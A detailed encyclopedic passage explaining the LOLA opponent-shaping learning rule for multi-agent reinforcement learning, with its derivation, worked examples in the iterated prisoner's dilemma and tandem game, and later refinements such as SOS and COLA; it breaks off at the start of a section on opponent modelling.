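# LOLA (2018): learning with opponent-learning awareness and the emergence of cooperation

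## Why independent learners defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) is a learning rule for artificial agents that train alongside other learning agents. A LOLA agent adjusts its behaviour partly to increase its own immediate reward and partly to influence the other agent's next learning step. Jakob Foerster and Richard Chen, who contributed equally, proposed the rule with Maruan Al-Shedivat, Shimon Whiteson, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). The six came from OpenAI, the University of Oxford, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. They released a first version of the paper in September 2017, alongside a plain-language OpenAI post, *Learning to model other minds* (2017), and presented the paper in Stockholm in July 2018 at AAMAS, the main academic conference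 on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems.

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (2018) studies how reciprocity, the habit of answering cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, could emerge among reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Each agent pursues only its own reward, and the aim was for agents to learn reciprocity without a programmer writing it in by hand. The researchers expected systems such as self-driving cars to meet in situations that mix shared and opposed interests, and warned of "disastrous outcomes" if learning algorithms could not arrive at reciprocity there. In the main test, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, ordinary learners defected, while pairs of LOLA agents usually learned the reciprocal strategy tit-for-tat. The result surprised the researchers, according to Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026)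 in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of accounts of unexpected behaviour in learning systems.

### The game

In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Foerster and colleagues used the following payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

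Suppose a player cooperates with probability x and the other with probability y. Weighting the four cells by their probabilities and collecting terms gives the player's expected payoff in the round:

payoff = −2 − x + 2y

Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other does. Apart from the constant −2, this is the donation game that LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) describe in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*, with a cost c of 1 to the cooperator and a benefit b of 2 to the other player. The formula has no xy term because the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection add up to −3, as do those of a lone defector and a lone cooperator. LaPorte and colleagues call this property "equal gains from switching". In a long game without discounting, it means that a player's average payoff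 depends only on how often each side cooperates, not on when.

If the players meet only once, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the single round's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Both players get −2, when they would have got −1 if both had cooperated.

### Policies and returns

Repetition lets a player respond to what happened earlier. An agent's policy gives its probability of taking each action in each situation. Foerster and colleagues considered memory-one policies, which depend only on what both players did in the previous round. Five probabilities define such a policy: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. In the table below, the first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the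 other player's.

| Policy | First round | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous as a simple and effective strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Foerster and colleagues justified the restriction to one round of memory by citing a 2012 result by William Press and Freeman Dyson, who proved that a player with a good memory-one strategy can in effect force the whole game to be played as a memory-one game.

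Each agent tries to increase its return, the total discounted reward it expects. A reward t rounds ahead is multiplied by γ^t. Foerster and colleagues set γ to 0.96, so a reward 17 rounds away counts about half as much as one now. They chose a high value because cooperation needs a long horizon. Multiplying the return by 1 − γ gives an average reward per round, which can be compared directly with the payoff table.

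For two memory-one policies nobody has to estimate the return by playing. The two policies together fix the chance of moving from any of the four outcomes to any other, and these chances fill a four-by-four matrix P. With p₀ as the list of probabilities of the four outcomes in the first round, and r as the list of player 1's payoffs (−1, −3, 0, −2), the discounted total is

V¹ = p₀ᵀ (I − γP)⁻¹ r

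where I is the identity matrix. The formula adds up the expected payoffs of all future rounds at once. It also lets a learner calculate exactly how its return would change if it altered any of its five probabilities, so when agents in this setting fail to cooperate, noise in the data is not to blame.

### Many equilibria, and no guide to choosing among them

Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium in the repeated game. If one player always defects, each cooperative move lowers the other's payoff by 1 and brings no later gain.

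Against tit-for-tat, however, the best reply is to cooperate in every round. Cooperating still lowers a player's payoff by 1 in the current round, but the opponent copies the move in the next round, which raises the player's payoff by 2, or 1.92 after discounting. Each act of cooperation therefore yields a net gain of 0.92. Cooperating throughout gives a discounted average of −1 per round, while defecting throughout gives 0 once and −2 in every later round, a discounted average of −1.92. Since tit-for-tat also cooperates throughout when it meets tit-for-tat, neither of two such players can gain by switching strategy.

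Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, nevertheless deny that two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium. The disagreement is over the definition of equilibrium. The pair meets Nash's condition along the path the game actually takes, but it is not subgame perfect, which would require a best reply after every possible history. After an accidental defection, tit-for-tat retaliates, although the arithmetic above shows that continuing to cooperate would be better. Always-defect and grim trigger are subgame perfect here.

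The full list of equilibria is endless. The folk theorem of game theory establishes that a sufficiently patient pair can sustain almost any pair of average payoffs that leaves each player no worse off than it could guarantee alone. Even within memory-one policies the cooperative equilibria fill a region. LaPorte and colleagues give the conditions for the game without discounting. The policy must always cooperate after mutual cooperation, and with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2 it must also satisfy

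p(CD) + p(DD) ≤ 1 and p(CD) + ½ p(DC) ≤ 1

where p(CD) is the chance of cooperating after being the lone cooperator, and so on. Roughly, the player must not be too forgiving towards someone who has just exploited it.

Cooperation between self-interested players is stable once it exists. But Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that the folk theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium players will reach. That depends on how they learn and which strategies they start with.

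### What a naive learner does

The standard method, and the baseline in the LOLA paper, is the naive learner. Write θ¹ for the parameters of agent 1's policy (the numbers that learning adjusts), θ² for those of agent 2, and V¹(θ¹, θ²) for agent 1's return. At every step agent 1 makes the update

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇_θ¹ V¹(θ¹, θ²)

The gradient ∇_θ¹ V¹ is the direction in which a small change to agent 1's own parameters raises its return fastest, and δ is the step size. Agent 2 updates its own parameters in the same way to raise its own return. Each agent computes its gradient as if the other's parameters were fixed, even though the other is about to change them. Foerster and colleagues attribute the failure to cooperate to this treatment of the other agent as a "static part of the environment".

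A naive learner does take account of how its opponent reacts within the game. If the opponent currently plays tit-for-tat, the gradient correctly favours cooperation. The trouble is that most opponents do not reciprocate strongly enough, and Wolfe and Plotkin's analysis shows how much is enough. They study reactive policies, memory-one policies that respond only to the other player's last move. Let the opponent cooperate with probability p after a cooperative move and q after a defection, and let r = p − q measure its reciprocity. If the learner cooperates in a fraction x of rounds over a long game, the opponent cooperates in a fraction q + rx. Putting this into the payoff formula gives

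payoff = −2 + 2q + (2r − 1)x

Cooperating more increases the learner's return only if r exceeds one half, or in general c/b. Discounting at 0.96 raises this threshold slightly, to 0.52. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, well above the threshold. If an opponent's p and q are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, r exceeds one half only one time in eight. In the other seven cases, the gradient lowers the learner's probability of cooperating after either move.

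While each learner's reciprocity, r, is below one half, each pushes the other towards defection, and this pressure reinforces itself. In Wolfe and Plotkin's equations, the pressure on p is proportional to how often the opponent cooperates, and the pressure on q to how often it defects. As defections become more common, q, the probability of cooperating after a defection, therefore falls faster, which makes cooperation less likely to restart. Near always-defect, r is close to zero and every further cooperative move is almost a pure loss.

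If one learner raised its reciprocity above one half, its opponent's gradient would turn towards cooperation, and each extra unit of the opponent's cooperation would add 2 to the learner's payoff. This is the strongest reason for a selfish learner to become reciprocal, but the naive update leaves it out because it holds the opponent's parameters, θ², constant. LOLA adds a term for the learner's effect on its opponent's update.

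Experiments outside the LOLA paper fit this account. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of memory-one agents by gradient steps and started every game as if both players had just cooperated, the most favourable opening. Cooperation emerged reliably only when they cut the reward for defecting on a cooperator so far that the game stopped being a dilemma. They attribute this to basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which learning leads to a given equilibrium. Simple mutual defection often has a larger basin than the policies that sustain cooperation. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of foresight separately. Ordinary gradient learners reached cooperation in 8% of runs. Agents that anticipated only their own future updates did no better, also at 8%, while methods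 that anticipated the other agent's updates reached 32–37%.

### Independent learners that do cooperate

Independent learning can sometimes lead to cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated populations of 2,500 naive learners, each playing against all the others. When all had the same learning rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied widely, it settled on generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. Slow learners made the difference because they stayed highly reciprocal while the fast ones were becoming less so, but a single pair of learners has no such group of slow learners to maintain reciprocity.

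Q-learners can also escape mutual defection. Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation and mostly picks the action with the higher estimate. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that two such learners can move from always defecting to the cooperative Pavlov policy if their starting estimates are optimistic. Repeated mutual defection lowers the estimated value of defecting until cooperation looks better, and because both players use the same table, they switch in the same round. The proof depends on that shared table. It also requires the discount factor γ to exceed the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. With the payoffs in the LOLA paper this ratio is exactly 1, so no discount factor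 below 1 meets the requirement. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that independent learners always end up defecting, but it does not apply to the game in which Foerster and colleagues tested them.

### Earlier attempts to cope with learning opponents

Researchers had known for years that when other agents are also learning, the best response to them keeps changing. Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, responded with WoLF ("Win or Learn Fast"), in which an agent learns slowly while it is winning and quickly while it is losing. They proved that this makes learning converge in a restricted class of repeated games. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *AWESOME*, obtained a guarantee for all finite repeated games. Their agent computes an equilibrium in advance, adapts to the other players while their behaviour looks stationary, and returns to the equilibrium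 when it does not. This is an equilibrium of the single-round game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Conitzer and Sandholm knew that repeated games have other equilibria, in which players condition their behaviour on what others have done, but they preferred the single-round kind as simpler and more robust. Both methods aim at stable learning, and neither has an agent try to influence what its opponent learns.

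Lerer and Peysakhovich produced reciprocity by building an agent from two policies, each trained through self-play. Agents training the selfish policy received only their own reward, while those training the cooperative policy received the sum of both players' rewards. The combined agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running estimate of how much its partner has gained by defecting. When the total passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy just long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained, then returns to cooperating. In a coin-collecting game with the same conflict of interest, two of these agents averaged 63 points each, compared with 2 for a selfish pair and 68 for a pair of unconditional cooperators. A selfish learner trained against such an agent learned to cooperate.

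Foerster and colleagues considered Lerer and Peysakhovich's work the closest to their own, but objected that its reciprocity was "directly coded into the algorithm via heuristics", which limited how far it would generalise. The designer has to specify what counts as cooperation and when to punish. Lerer and Peysakhovich built their agent for a single game with an unknown partner, who has no time to learn. They noted that shaping a partner's learning requires longer interaction, and that the method of Foerster and colleagues also requires knowing the partner's learning rule.

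## How LOLA changes the learning step

Where a naive learner holds the opponent's policy fixed, a LOLA agent works with the return it expects after the opponent's next learning step.

### Deriving the rule

Foerster and colleagues derive the update for agent 1 in a two-player game, and the same derivation works for any number of agents. Agent 1 maximises

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²)

where Δθ² is the change that agent 2 is about to make to its parameters. If that change is small, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the return as a straight line over short distances, gives

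V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇_θ² V¹(θ¹, θ²)

Agent 1 now needs a prediction of Δθ². Foerster and colleagues assume that agent 2 is a naive learner:

Δθ² = η ∇_θ² V²(θ¹, θ²)

The constant η is the look-ahead rate, the size of the learning step that agent 1 assumes its opponent will take. V² depends on both policies, so the predicted step does too, and agent 1 can alter it by altering θ¹. Substituting the prediction into the expansion and differentiating with respect to θ¹ gives the LOLA update:

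θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇_θ¹ V¹ + δη (∇_θ² V¹)ᵀ ∇_θ¹∇_θ² V²

Without its last term, this is the naive update. The last term, usually called the shaping term, is a product of two derivatives. The vector ∇_θ² V¹ measures how agent 1's return would change if agent 2's parameters changed. The matrix ∇_θ¹∇_θ² V² measures how a change in agent 1's parameters would alter agent 2's gradient, and so the direction in which agent 2 learns. Their product gives the changes in agent 1's policy that would make agent 2's learning increase agent 1's return.

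If agent 1's policy has no effect on agent 2's gradient, the shaping term is zero. This happens in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent loses the same amount by cooperating whatever the other does, so a LOLA agent learns to defect just as a naive learner does. In the repeated game, agent 1 can change what agent 2 gains from cooperating by responding to agent 2's moves. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, gave agents a similar influence within a single round by letting each condition its move on a prediction of the other's. Pairs of opponent-aware learners then cooperated reliably.

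The full derivative of the expanded return has one more term, (∇_θ¹∇_θ² V¹) Δθ². It adjusts agent 1's gradient to the policy that agent 2 is about to have, but does not push agent 1 to change that policy. Hutter labels this term "anticipate" and the shaping term "shape". Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipation term to focus on shaping, and left its effect to future work. Later researchers restored it.

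### What the agent must know

To compute the update, agent 1 needs agent 2's current parameters and its return function V², which in a matrix game means its payoffs. It must also know, or assume, how agent 2 learns. Foerster and colleagues relaxed the need for the true parameters with opponent modelling, in which agent 1 observes agent 2's actions and uses the parameters that make those actions most likely. Agent 1 must still assume the payoffs and the learning rule.

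The look-ahead rate η is also an assumption, and it need not match the step that agent 2 actually takes. As η approaches zero, LOLA becomes naive learning. Hutter points out that an η much larger than the opponent's true step size amounts to looking several of the opponent's steps ahead. This is only an approximation, because the rule still extends a single gradient in a straight line. *DiCE* (2018) presents a version that computes any number of opponent steps in turn and differentiates through all of them.

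LOLA is also hard to compute for large models. The matrix of second derivatives has one entry for every pairing of a parameter of agent 1 with a parameter of agent 2. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) cites this quadratic growth as the reason LOLA is impractical for language models. Software can compute the product in the shaping term without building the whole matrix, but it must still differentiate twice. The second derivatives are also noisy when agents estimate their returns from sampled play. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists this weakness alongside the assumed learning rule and the short horizon.

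### A worked example

The following example is an illustration, and its numbers come from no published experiment. Agent 2 cooperates with a fixed probability c in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability p after agent 2 has cooperated and q after it has defected. Over a long game, agent 1 therefore cooperates in a fraction cp + (1 − c)q of rounds. With the payoffs from the LOLA paper, the average returns are

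V¹ = −2 − [cp + (1 − c)q] + 2c

V² = −2 − c + 2[cp + (1 − c)q]

Agent 1's naive gradient is −c for p and −(1 − c) for q. Neither can be positive, so naive learning makes agent 1 cooperate less and less after either move.

To compute the shaping term, agent 1 first needs to know how much it gains when agent 2 cooperates more. The derivative of V¹ with respect to c is 2 − (p − q), because agent 1 gains 2 from agent 2's cooperation and loses p − q through the extra cooperation it gives in return. Agent 2's own gradient on c is −1 + 2(p − q), which rises by 2 for each unit of p and falls by 2 for each unit of q. The shaping term therefore adds 2η(2 − (p − q)) to the gradient for p and subtracts the same amount from the gradient for q. This amount does not depend on c, so agent 1 has this reason to reciprocate even when agent 2 rarely cooperates.

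With c, p and q all at 0.5 and η at 1, the directions are as follows.

| | p, after cooperation | q, after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Naive gradient | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shaping term | +4 | −4 |
| LOLA direction | +3.5 | −4.5 |

A step of size 0.1 moves p to 0.85 and q to 0.05, a policy close to tit-for-tat. Agent 2's gradient on c changes from −1 to +0.6, so a naive agent 2 now learns to cooperate. If it takes a step of the same size, c rises to 0.56 and agent 1's average return is −1.38. If agent 1 had taken a naive step instead, c would have fallen to 0.4 and agent 1's average return would have been −1.65.

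The result depends on the look-ahead rate. If η is below 0.125, the shaping term is too weak to outweigh the immediate loss from cooperating, and p falls. An η of 1 is too large to take literally here, since the predicted value of c would drop from 0.5 to −0.5. At η = 0.5, the predicted value drops to zero, and the directions are still +1.5 and −2.5. Practical versions avoid impossible probabilities by adjusting the log-odds of cooperating, which can take any value.

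Experiments show the same dependence on η. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) trained agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma at several look-ahead rates. At a rate of 0.03, every method they compared led to mutual defection, while at 1.0 LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat.

### Where the rule overshoots

Strong shaping has a cost when both agents use it. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, demonstrated this with the tandem game. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing in opposite directions and choose how hard to pedal, x and y, with negative numbers for pedalling backwards. They move smoothly only if x is close to −y, but each finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses, which they try to minimise, are

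L¹ = (x + y)² − 2x and L² = (x + y)² − 2y

Each rider's own gradient is 2(x + y) − 2, so two naive learners settle at a point where x + y = 1. All these points are stable fixed points, meaning that every agent's own gradient is zero and the second derivatives satisfy a condition that generalises the test for a minimum of a single function.

LOLA agents do not stay at these points. Suppose both use α as their step size and look-ahead rate. If rider 1 raises x by one unit, the gradient of L² rises by 2, so rider 1 predicts that rider 2 will lower y by an extra 2α. At x + y = 1, each unit taken off y would reduce rider 1's loss by 2, so pedalling harder appears to bring rider 1 an additional gain of 4α per unit. Rider 2 makes the same calculation. Each expects the other to ease off, so both pedal harder, and x + y rises until the quadratic loss outweighs the expected gain.

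With the anticipation term restored, as Letcher and colleagues prefer, the pair settles at

x + y = (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α)

Neither the restored term nor the Taylor expansion causes the overshoot. Hutter solved the game for agents that use the anticipated return directly, without expanding it, and they overshoot too. The table compares the versions at α = 0.1 and x = y. The row for the original rule follows from the 2018 update by the same algebra.

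| Learning rule | x + y at rest | At α = 0.1 | Loss for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| LOLA, original rule | 1/(1 − 2α) | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| LOLA, anticipation restored | (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α) | 4/3 | 4/9 |
| LOLA, no Taylor expansion | (1 − 2α + 4α²)/(1 − 2α)² | 1.31 | 0.41 |

In 300 training runs with the anticipation term restored, Letcher and colleagues measured an average loss of 4/9, as predicted. They called the behaviour "arrogant". As α approaches one quarter, the resting point in their formula moves to infinity, and above one quarter the pair diverges. A very small α makes the error negligible but learning very slow. In the prisoner's dilemma, a look-ahead rate that is too low also removes the cooperation that LOLA was meant to produce.

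A similar failure occurs in Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. In the version used by Willi and colleagues, each driver receives −100 for a crash, and a driver who swerves alone receives −1. At high look-ahead rates, agents using LOLA with the Taylor expansion crashed, while those using the unexpanded version swerved. Chicken was the only game in which the two versions learned different behaviour. Hutter used the unexpanded version in a different form of Chicken and found that opponent-aware learning could still end with neither driver swerving.

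### LookAhead: prediction without shaping

One remedy is to predict the opponent's learning step without trying to influence it. Zhang and Lesser proposed such a rule in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction* (2010), and Letcher and colleagues later named it LookAhead. A LookAhead agent forecasts the opponent's next policy and follows the gradient of its own return against that forecast. It treats the forecast as fixed, as if its own choice could not change it.

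LOLA agents choose new parameters as if the opponent's next step will respond to them, but Letcher and colleagues observe that the opponent cannot see those parameters until the step after that.

Zhang and Lesser studied two-player, two-action repeated games in which each player's strategy is a single probability. With plain gradient ascent, the players' average payoffs approach those of a Nash equilibrium, but their strategies may circle forever. Zhang and Lesser proved that LookAhead makes the strategies themselves converge to an equilibrium, even if the other player uses plain gradient ascent. The forecast must be short, since a long one can lead the players to a point that is not an equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues extended the guarantee to differentiable games, which can have any number of agents with smooth losses. In these games, LookAhead converges to a stable fixed point if it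 starts close enough to that point and takes small enough steps.

The drawback is that LookAhead agents tend not to learn to cooperate. In the worked example, a LookAhead agent would replace c with a forecast ĉ, and its gradients would be −ĉ for p and −(1 − ĉ) for q. Because ĉ is a probability, neither gradient can be positive, so the agent never learns to reward cooperation. Letcher and colleagues trained pairs of LookAhead agents on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and the pairs mostly defected.

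### Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues therefore combined LookAhead and LOLA in Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which takes the LookAhead step and adds the shaping term multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 gives LookAhead, and a weight of 1 gives LOLA with the anticipation term restored. SOS recalculates the weight at every step, using the smaller of the values that two criteria allow.

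- **Direction.** If the shaping term points broadly the same way as the LookAhead step, the weight can be 1. If the two conflict, the algorithm reduces the weight as far as necessary to keep a set share of the LookAhead step's progress in its own direction. With the setting that Letcher and colleagues used, that share is one half.
- **Distance.** When the agents' combined naive gradient is shorter than a chosen threshold, the weight can be no more than the square of its length. Shaping therefore fades out as the agents approach a fixed point.

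Letcher and colleagues proved that, with small enough steps, SOS converges to a stable fixed point if it starts close enough to one. They also proved that SOS can converge only to fixed points of the game, and that from random starts it almost surely avoids strict saddles, fixed points that some direction leads away from. The convergence proof requires the game's matrix of second derivatives to be invertible at the stable point. It does not cover the tandem game, where the matrix is not invertible because the stable points form a continuous line. In experiments on that game, SOS agents reached an average loss of 0 over 300 runs.

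These theorems do not predict which stable point a pair will reach, so they do not guarantee cooperation. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, however, SOS pairs mostly learned tit-for-tat and did about as well as LOLA pairs. Enough shaping evidently remains early in training, when the agents are far from any fixed point, to produce cooperation.

Hutter found a game in which the direction criterion removes useful shaping. A proposer offers to split $10 either equally or $8 to $2 in its own favour, and a responder may reject the unequal offer, in which case both get nothing. Accepting $2 is always better than getting nothing, so the responder's naive gradient always favours acceptance. A LOLA responder with a high enough look-ahead rate can learn to reject, because its refusals push the proposer towards fair offers. An SOS responder cannot learn this because it has only one parameter, so any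 step that agrees in direction with LookAhead must also raise its probability of accepting.

SOS also relies on some coordination. Letcher and colleagues applied the same weight to all agents, which would be hard to arrange among agents with different owners. Hutter had each agent calculate its own weight and tested each pairing of SOS and LOLA in the tandem game. Two SOS agents did better than two LOLA agents, but LOLA exploited SOS and was the better choice against either rule. Choosing a learning rule is therefore a prisoner's dilemma for the people who deploy the agents. Hutter expected competitors to choose LOLA unless they had an agreement.

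### Removing the false assumption

LOLA agents assume that their opponent is a naive learner. When two LOLA agents play each other, both are wrong, and Letcher had suggested that this mistake might cause the overshooting. Foerster and colleagues had already described a way to correct it in stages. A second-order LOLA agent assumes that its opponent uses ordinary LOLA, a third-order agent assumes a second-order opponent, and so on. Each stage requires higher-order derivatives, which are hard to estimate from sampled play.

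Willi and colleagues call a pair of updates consistent if two agents using them predict each other correctly. The limit of this sequence is consistent if the updates and their derivatives both converge, but they do not always do so. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the measured inconsistency fell from 0.08 for LOLA to 0.000002 at the sixth order, while with a rate of 1 it rose from 128 to 131,072.

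Their own method, Consistent LOLA (COLA), goes directly to the end of the sequence. It looks for two update functions, f₁ and f₂, that satisfy

f₁ = −α ∇_θ¹ L¹(θ¹, θ² + f₂) and f₂ = −α ∇_θ² L²(θ¹ + f₁, θ²)

Each function is then the correct shaping response to the other. Willi and colleagues represented f₁ and f₂ as neural networks and trained them to minimise the difference between the two sides of each equation across many sampled pairs of policies. This method needs only second derivatives, and in the tandem game it found consistent updates at rates where the higher-order sequence diverged.

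Consistency does not restore the stable points. Willi and colleagues proved that in the tandem game at α = 1 there is a consistent pair of updates that preserves none of them. They also proved that no consistent pair of linear updates preserves more than one, whatever the look-ahead rate. At α = 0.1, their formulas give two linear solutions. One diverges, and the other settles at x + y ≈ 1.17, where each agent loses 0.20 in symmetric play. This is about half the loss under unexpanded LOLA, so correct prediction reduces the overshoot but doesn't remove it. Each agent still gains by making the other yield, even when it knows the other is trying to do the same. Willi and colleagues called this a "fundamental open problem" for opponent shaping.

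COLA made learning more robust. In a simple zero-sum game with losses xy and −xy, LOLA and SOS diverge whenever the rate α exceeds 1, while the linear consistent update converges for any α. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma at a high rate, COLA agents earned close to the best possible joint return with a noisy strategy that resembled tit-for-tat.

SOS and COLA still depend on the same private information as LOLA: the opponent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, avoided this by training a neural network in advance to act as the update rule. After each 20-round match, the network takes as input only the agent's own payoffs and record of play, then changes the agent's log-odds of cooperating in each situation. Against a naive learner in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, it raised the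 learner's cooperation from about half of the rounds to 92.9%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games using the agent's final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The cooperation therefore came from changes in the agent's policy during learning, as the idea of shaping predicts, although no one had written a shaping term into the rule.

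## What the experiments found

### Two repeated games

Foerster and colleagues first tested LOLA in two repeated games with memory-one policies, the iterated prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies. For each game and learning rule, they trained 50 pairs of agents from random starting policies. The agents calculated their gradients exactly in one version of the test and estimated them from sampled games in the other.

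| Learning rule | Dilemma: tit-for-tat | Dilemma: average return | Pennies: equilibrium play | Pennies: standard deviation of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% | 0.06 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the average return is the easier figure to interpret because, under the payoff formula, it equals −2 plus the two players' average rate of cooperation. With exact gradients, LOLA agents therefore cooperated about 94% of the time and naive learners about 2%, with early rounds counting for more because of discounting. With sampled gradients, LOLA's rate fell to 83%.

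The tit-for-tat percentages are less clear, because Foerster and colleagues define them only as "the probability of agents playing TFT". They can't be shares of the 50 runs, since 66.4% of 50 is not a whole number. A fifth of the naive pairs can't have settled on mutual tit-for-tat either, because that would have raised the naive average to at least −1.8. The final policies do support the main claim. Naive learners defected after every outcome, while most LOLA agents' policies matched tit-for-tat. Lee and colleagues reran the exact version in 2026 and got almost the same returns, −1.04 for LOLA pairs and −1.98 for naive pairs.

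In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. Because one player's gain is always the other's loss, the players cannot both benefit from cooperating, so the game tests whether LOLA is useful outside social dilemmas. Naive learners drifted towards nearly fixed choices, which their opponents could exploit, and their returns swung widely. LOLA agents settled at the equilibrium. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent anticipates that exploiting a predictable opponent would leave it vulnerable to the opponent's next learning step. They lowered the discount factor from 0.96 to 0.9 for this game because this made learning more stable.

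They also held a round-robin tournament between LOLA with exact gradients and four older methods: two kinds of Q-learner, policy hill-climbing, and Bowling and Veloso's WoLF. Each pair played 1,000 episodes of 200 rounds. LOLA earned the highest average return in the prisoner's dilemma and finished in the middle in matching pennies. The first place is weak evidence of how LOLA would do against more evenly matched opponents, because none of its rivals tried to shape an opponent and only LOLA had exact derivatives of both players' returns. Lee and colleagues held a tournament in 2026 that included newer shaping methods. In it, a version of LOLA that had to infer its opponent's policy came second of nine in the prisoner's dilemma and sixth of seven in matching pennies.

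### Estimating the rule from sampled play

In larger games an agent cannot calculate its return exactly and has to estimate gradients from the games it plays. The standard reinforcement learning method estimates the ordinary gradient by multiplying each reward by the gradient of the log probability of the moves that led up to it, called their "score". Following this estimate makes moves that tend to precede high rewards more likely.

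Foerster and colleagues extended this method to the matrix of second derivatives in the shaping term. The two agents choose their moves independently, so the probability of any particular game splits into one factor for each agent, and differentiating with respect to both agents' parameters produces a product of two scores:

∇_θ¹∇_θ² V² = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r²ₜ S¹ₜ (S²ₜ)ᵀ ]

Here r²ₜ is agent 2's reward in round t, S¹ₜ is the sum of the scores of agent 1's moves through round t, and S²ₜ is the same sum for agent 2. E is the average over all games the two policies might produce.

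The formula is exact on average, but individual games scatter widely around that average. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma illustrates this. Suppose each agent cooperates with probability 0.5 and learns by adjusting its log-odds. The score is then +0.5 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting, and the four possible outcomes give these estimates:

| Outcome | Agent 2's reward | Product of scores | Estimate |
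|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Only agent 1 cooperates | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Only agent 2 cooperates | −3 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| Both defect | −2 | +0.25 | −0.50 |

The four estimates average to zero, which is correct, since an agent cannot shape its opponent in a single round. But an average over a few games is unreliable. The typical error is still about 0.06 after 64 games and about 0.007 after 4,000. Longer games are noisier because the formula multiplies each reward by two sums of scores from the moves before it. A sum of t independent scores typically grows like the square root of t, so the product of the two sums grows like t. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 games for every update.

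*DiCE*, written by a team that included three of LOLA's inventors, made such estimates easier to obtain. Machine-learning software can differentiate a formula automatically, but the usual formula for policy gradients treats sampled rewards as constants. That does no harm the first time. The second time, terms go missing: in one small example from the paper, the true second derivative is −4 and the usual method gives −2. DiCE instead multiplies each reward by

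exp(τ − stop(τ))

where τ is the sum of the log-probabilities of all moves so far by both agents, and "stop" instructs the software to treat what is inside the brackets as a constant. This factor always equals 1, so it leaves the estimated return as it was. Each time the software differentiates it, however, the correct scores appear.

With DiCE, a LOLA agent can differentiate directly through its opponent's simulated learning steps, without a Taylor expansion. In five runs of the prisoner's dilemma, agents using this version learned to cooperate from batches of only 64 games, while the original version did not learn stably from batches that small. The original 2018 formula for the second derivatives was already exact on average, so missing terms can't explain the difference. The direct differentiation may have helped, as may subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, to reduce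 noise. In the DiCE experiments, the baseline was essential for accurate gradients. *Loaded DiCE* (2019) let agents replace full sampled returns with learned estimates, which reduces noise but adds some bias.

### Opponent modelling and the Coin Game

With opponent modelling, an agent replaces its opponent's true parameters with an estimate, θ̂², which it fits to the opponent's observed moves:

θ̂² = argmax over θ² of Σₜ log π_θ²(u²ₜ | sₜ)

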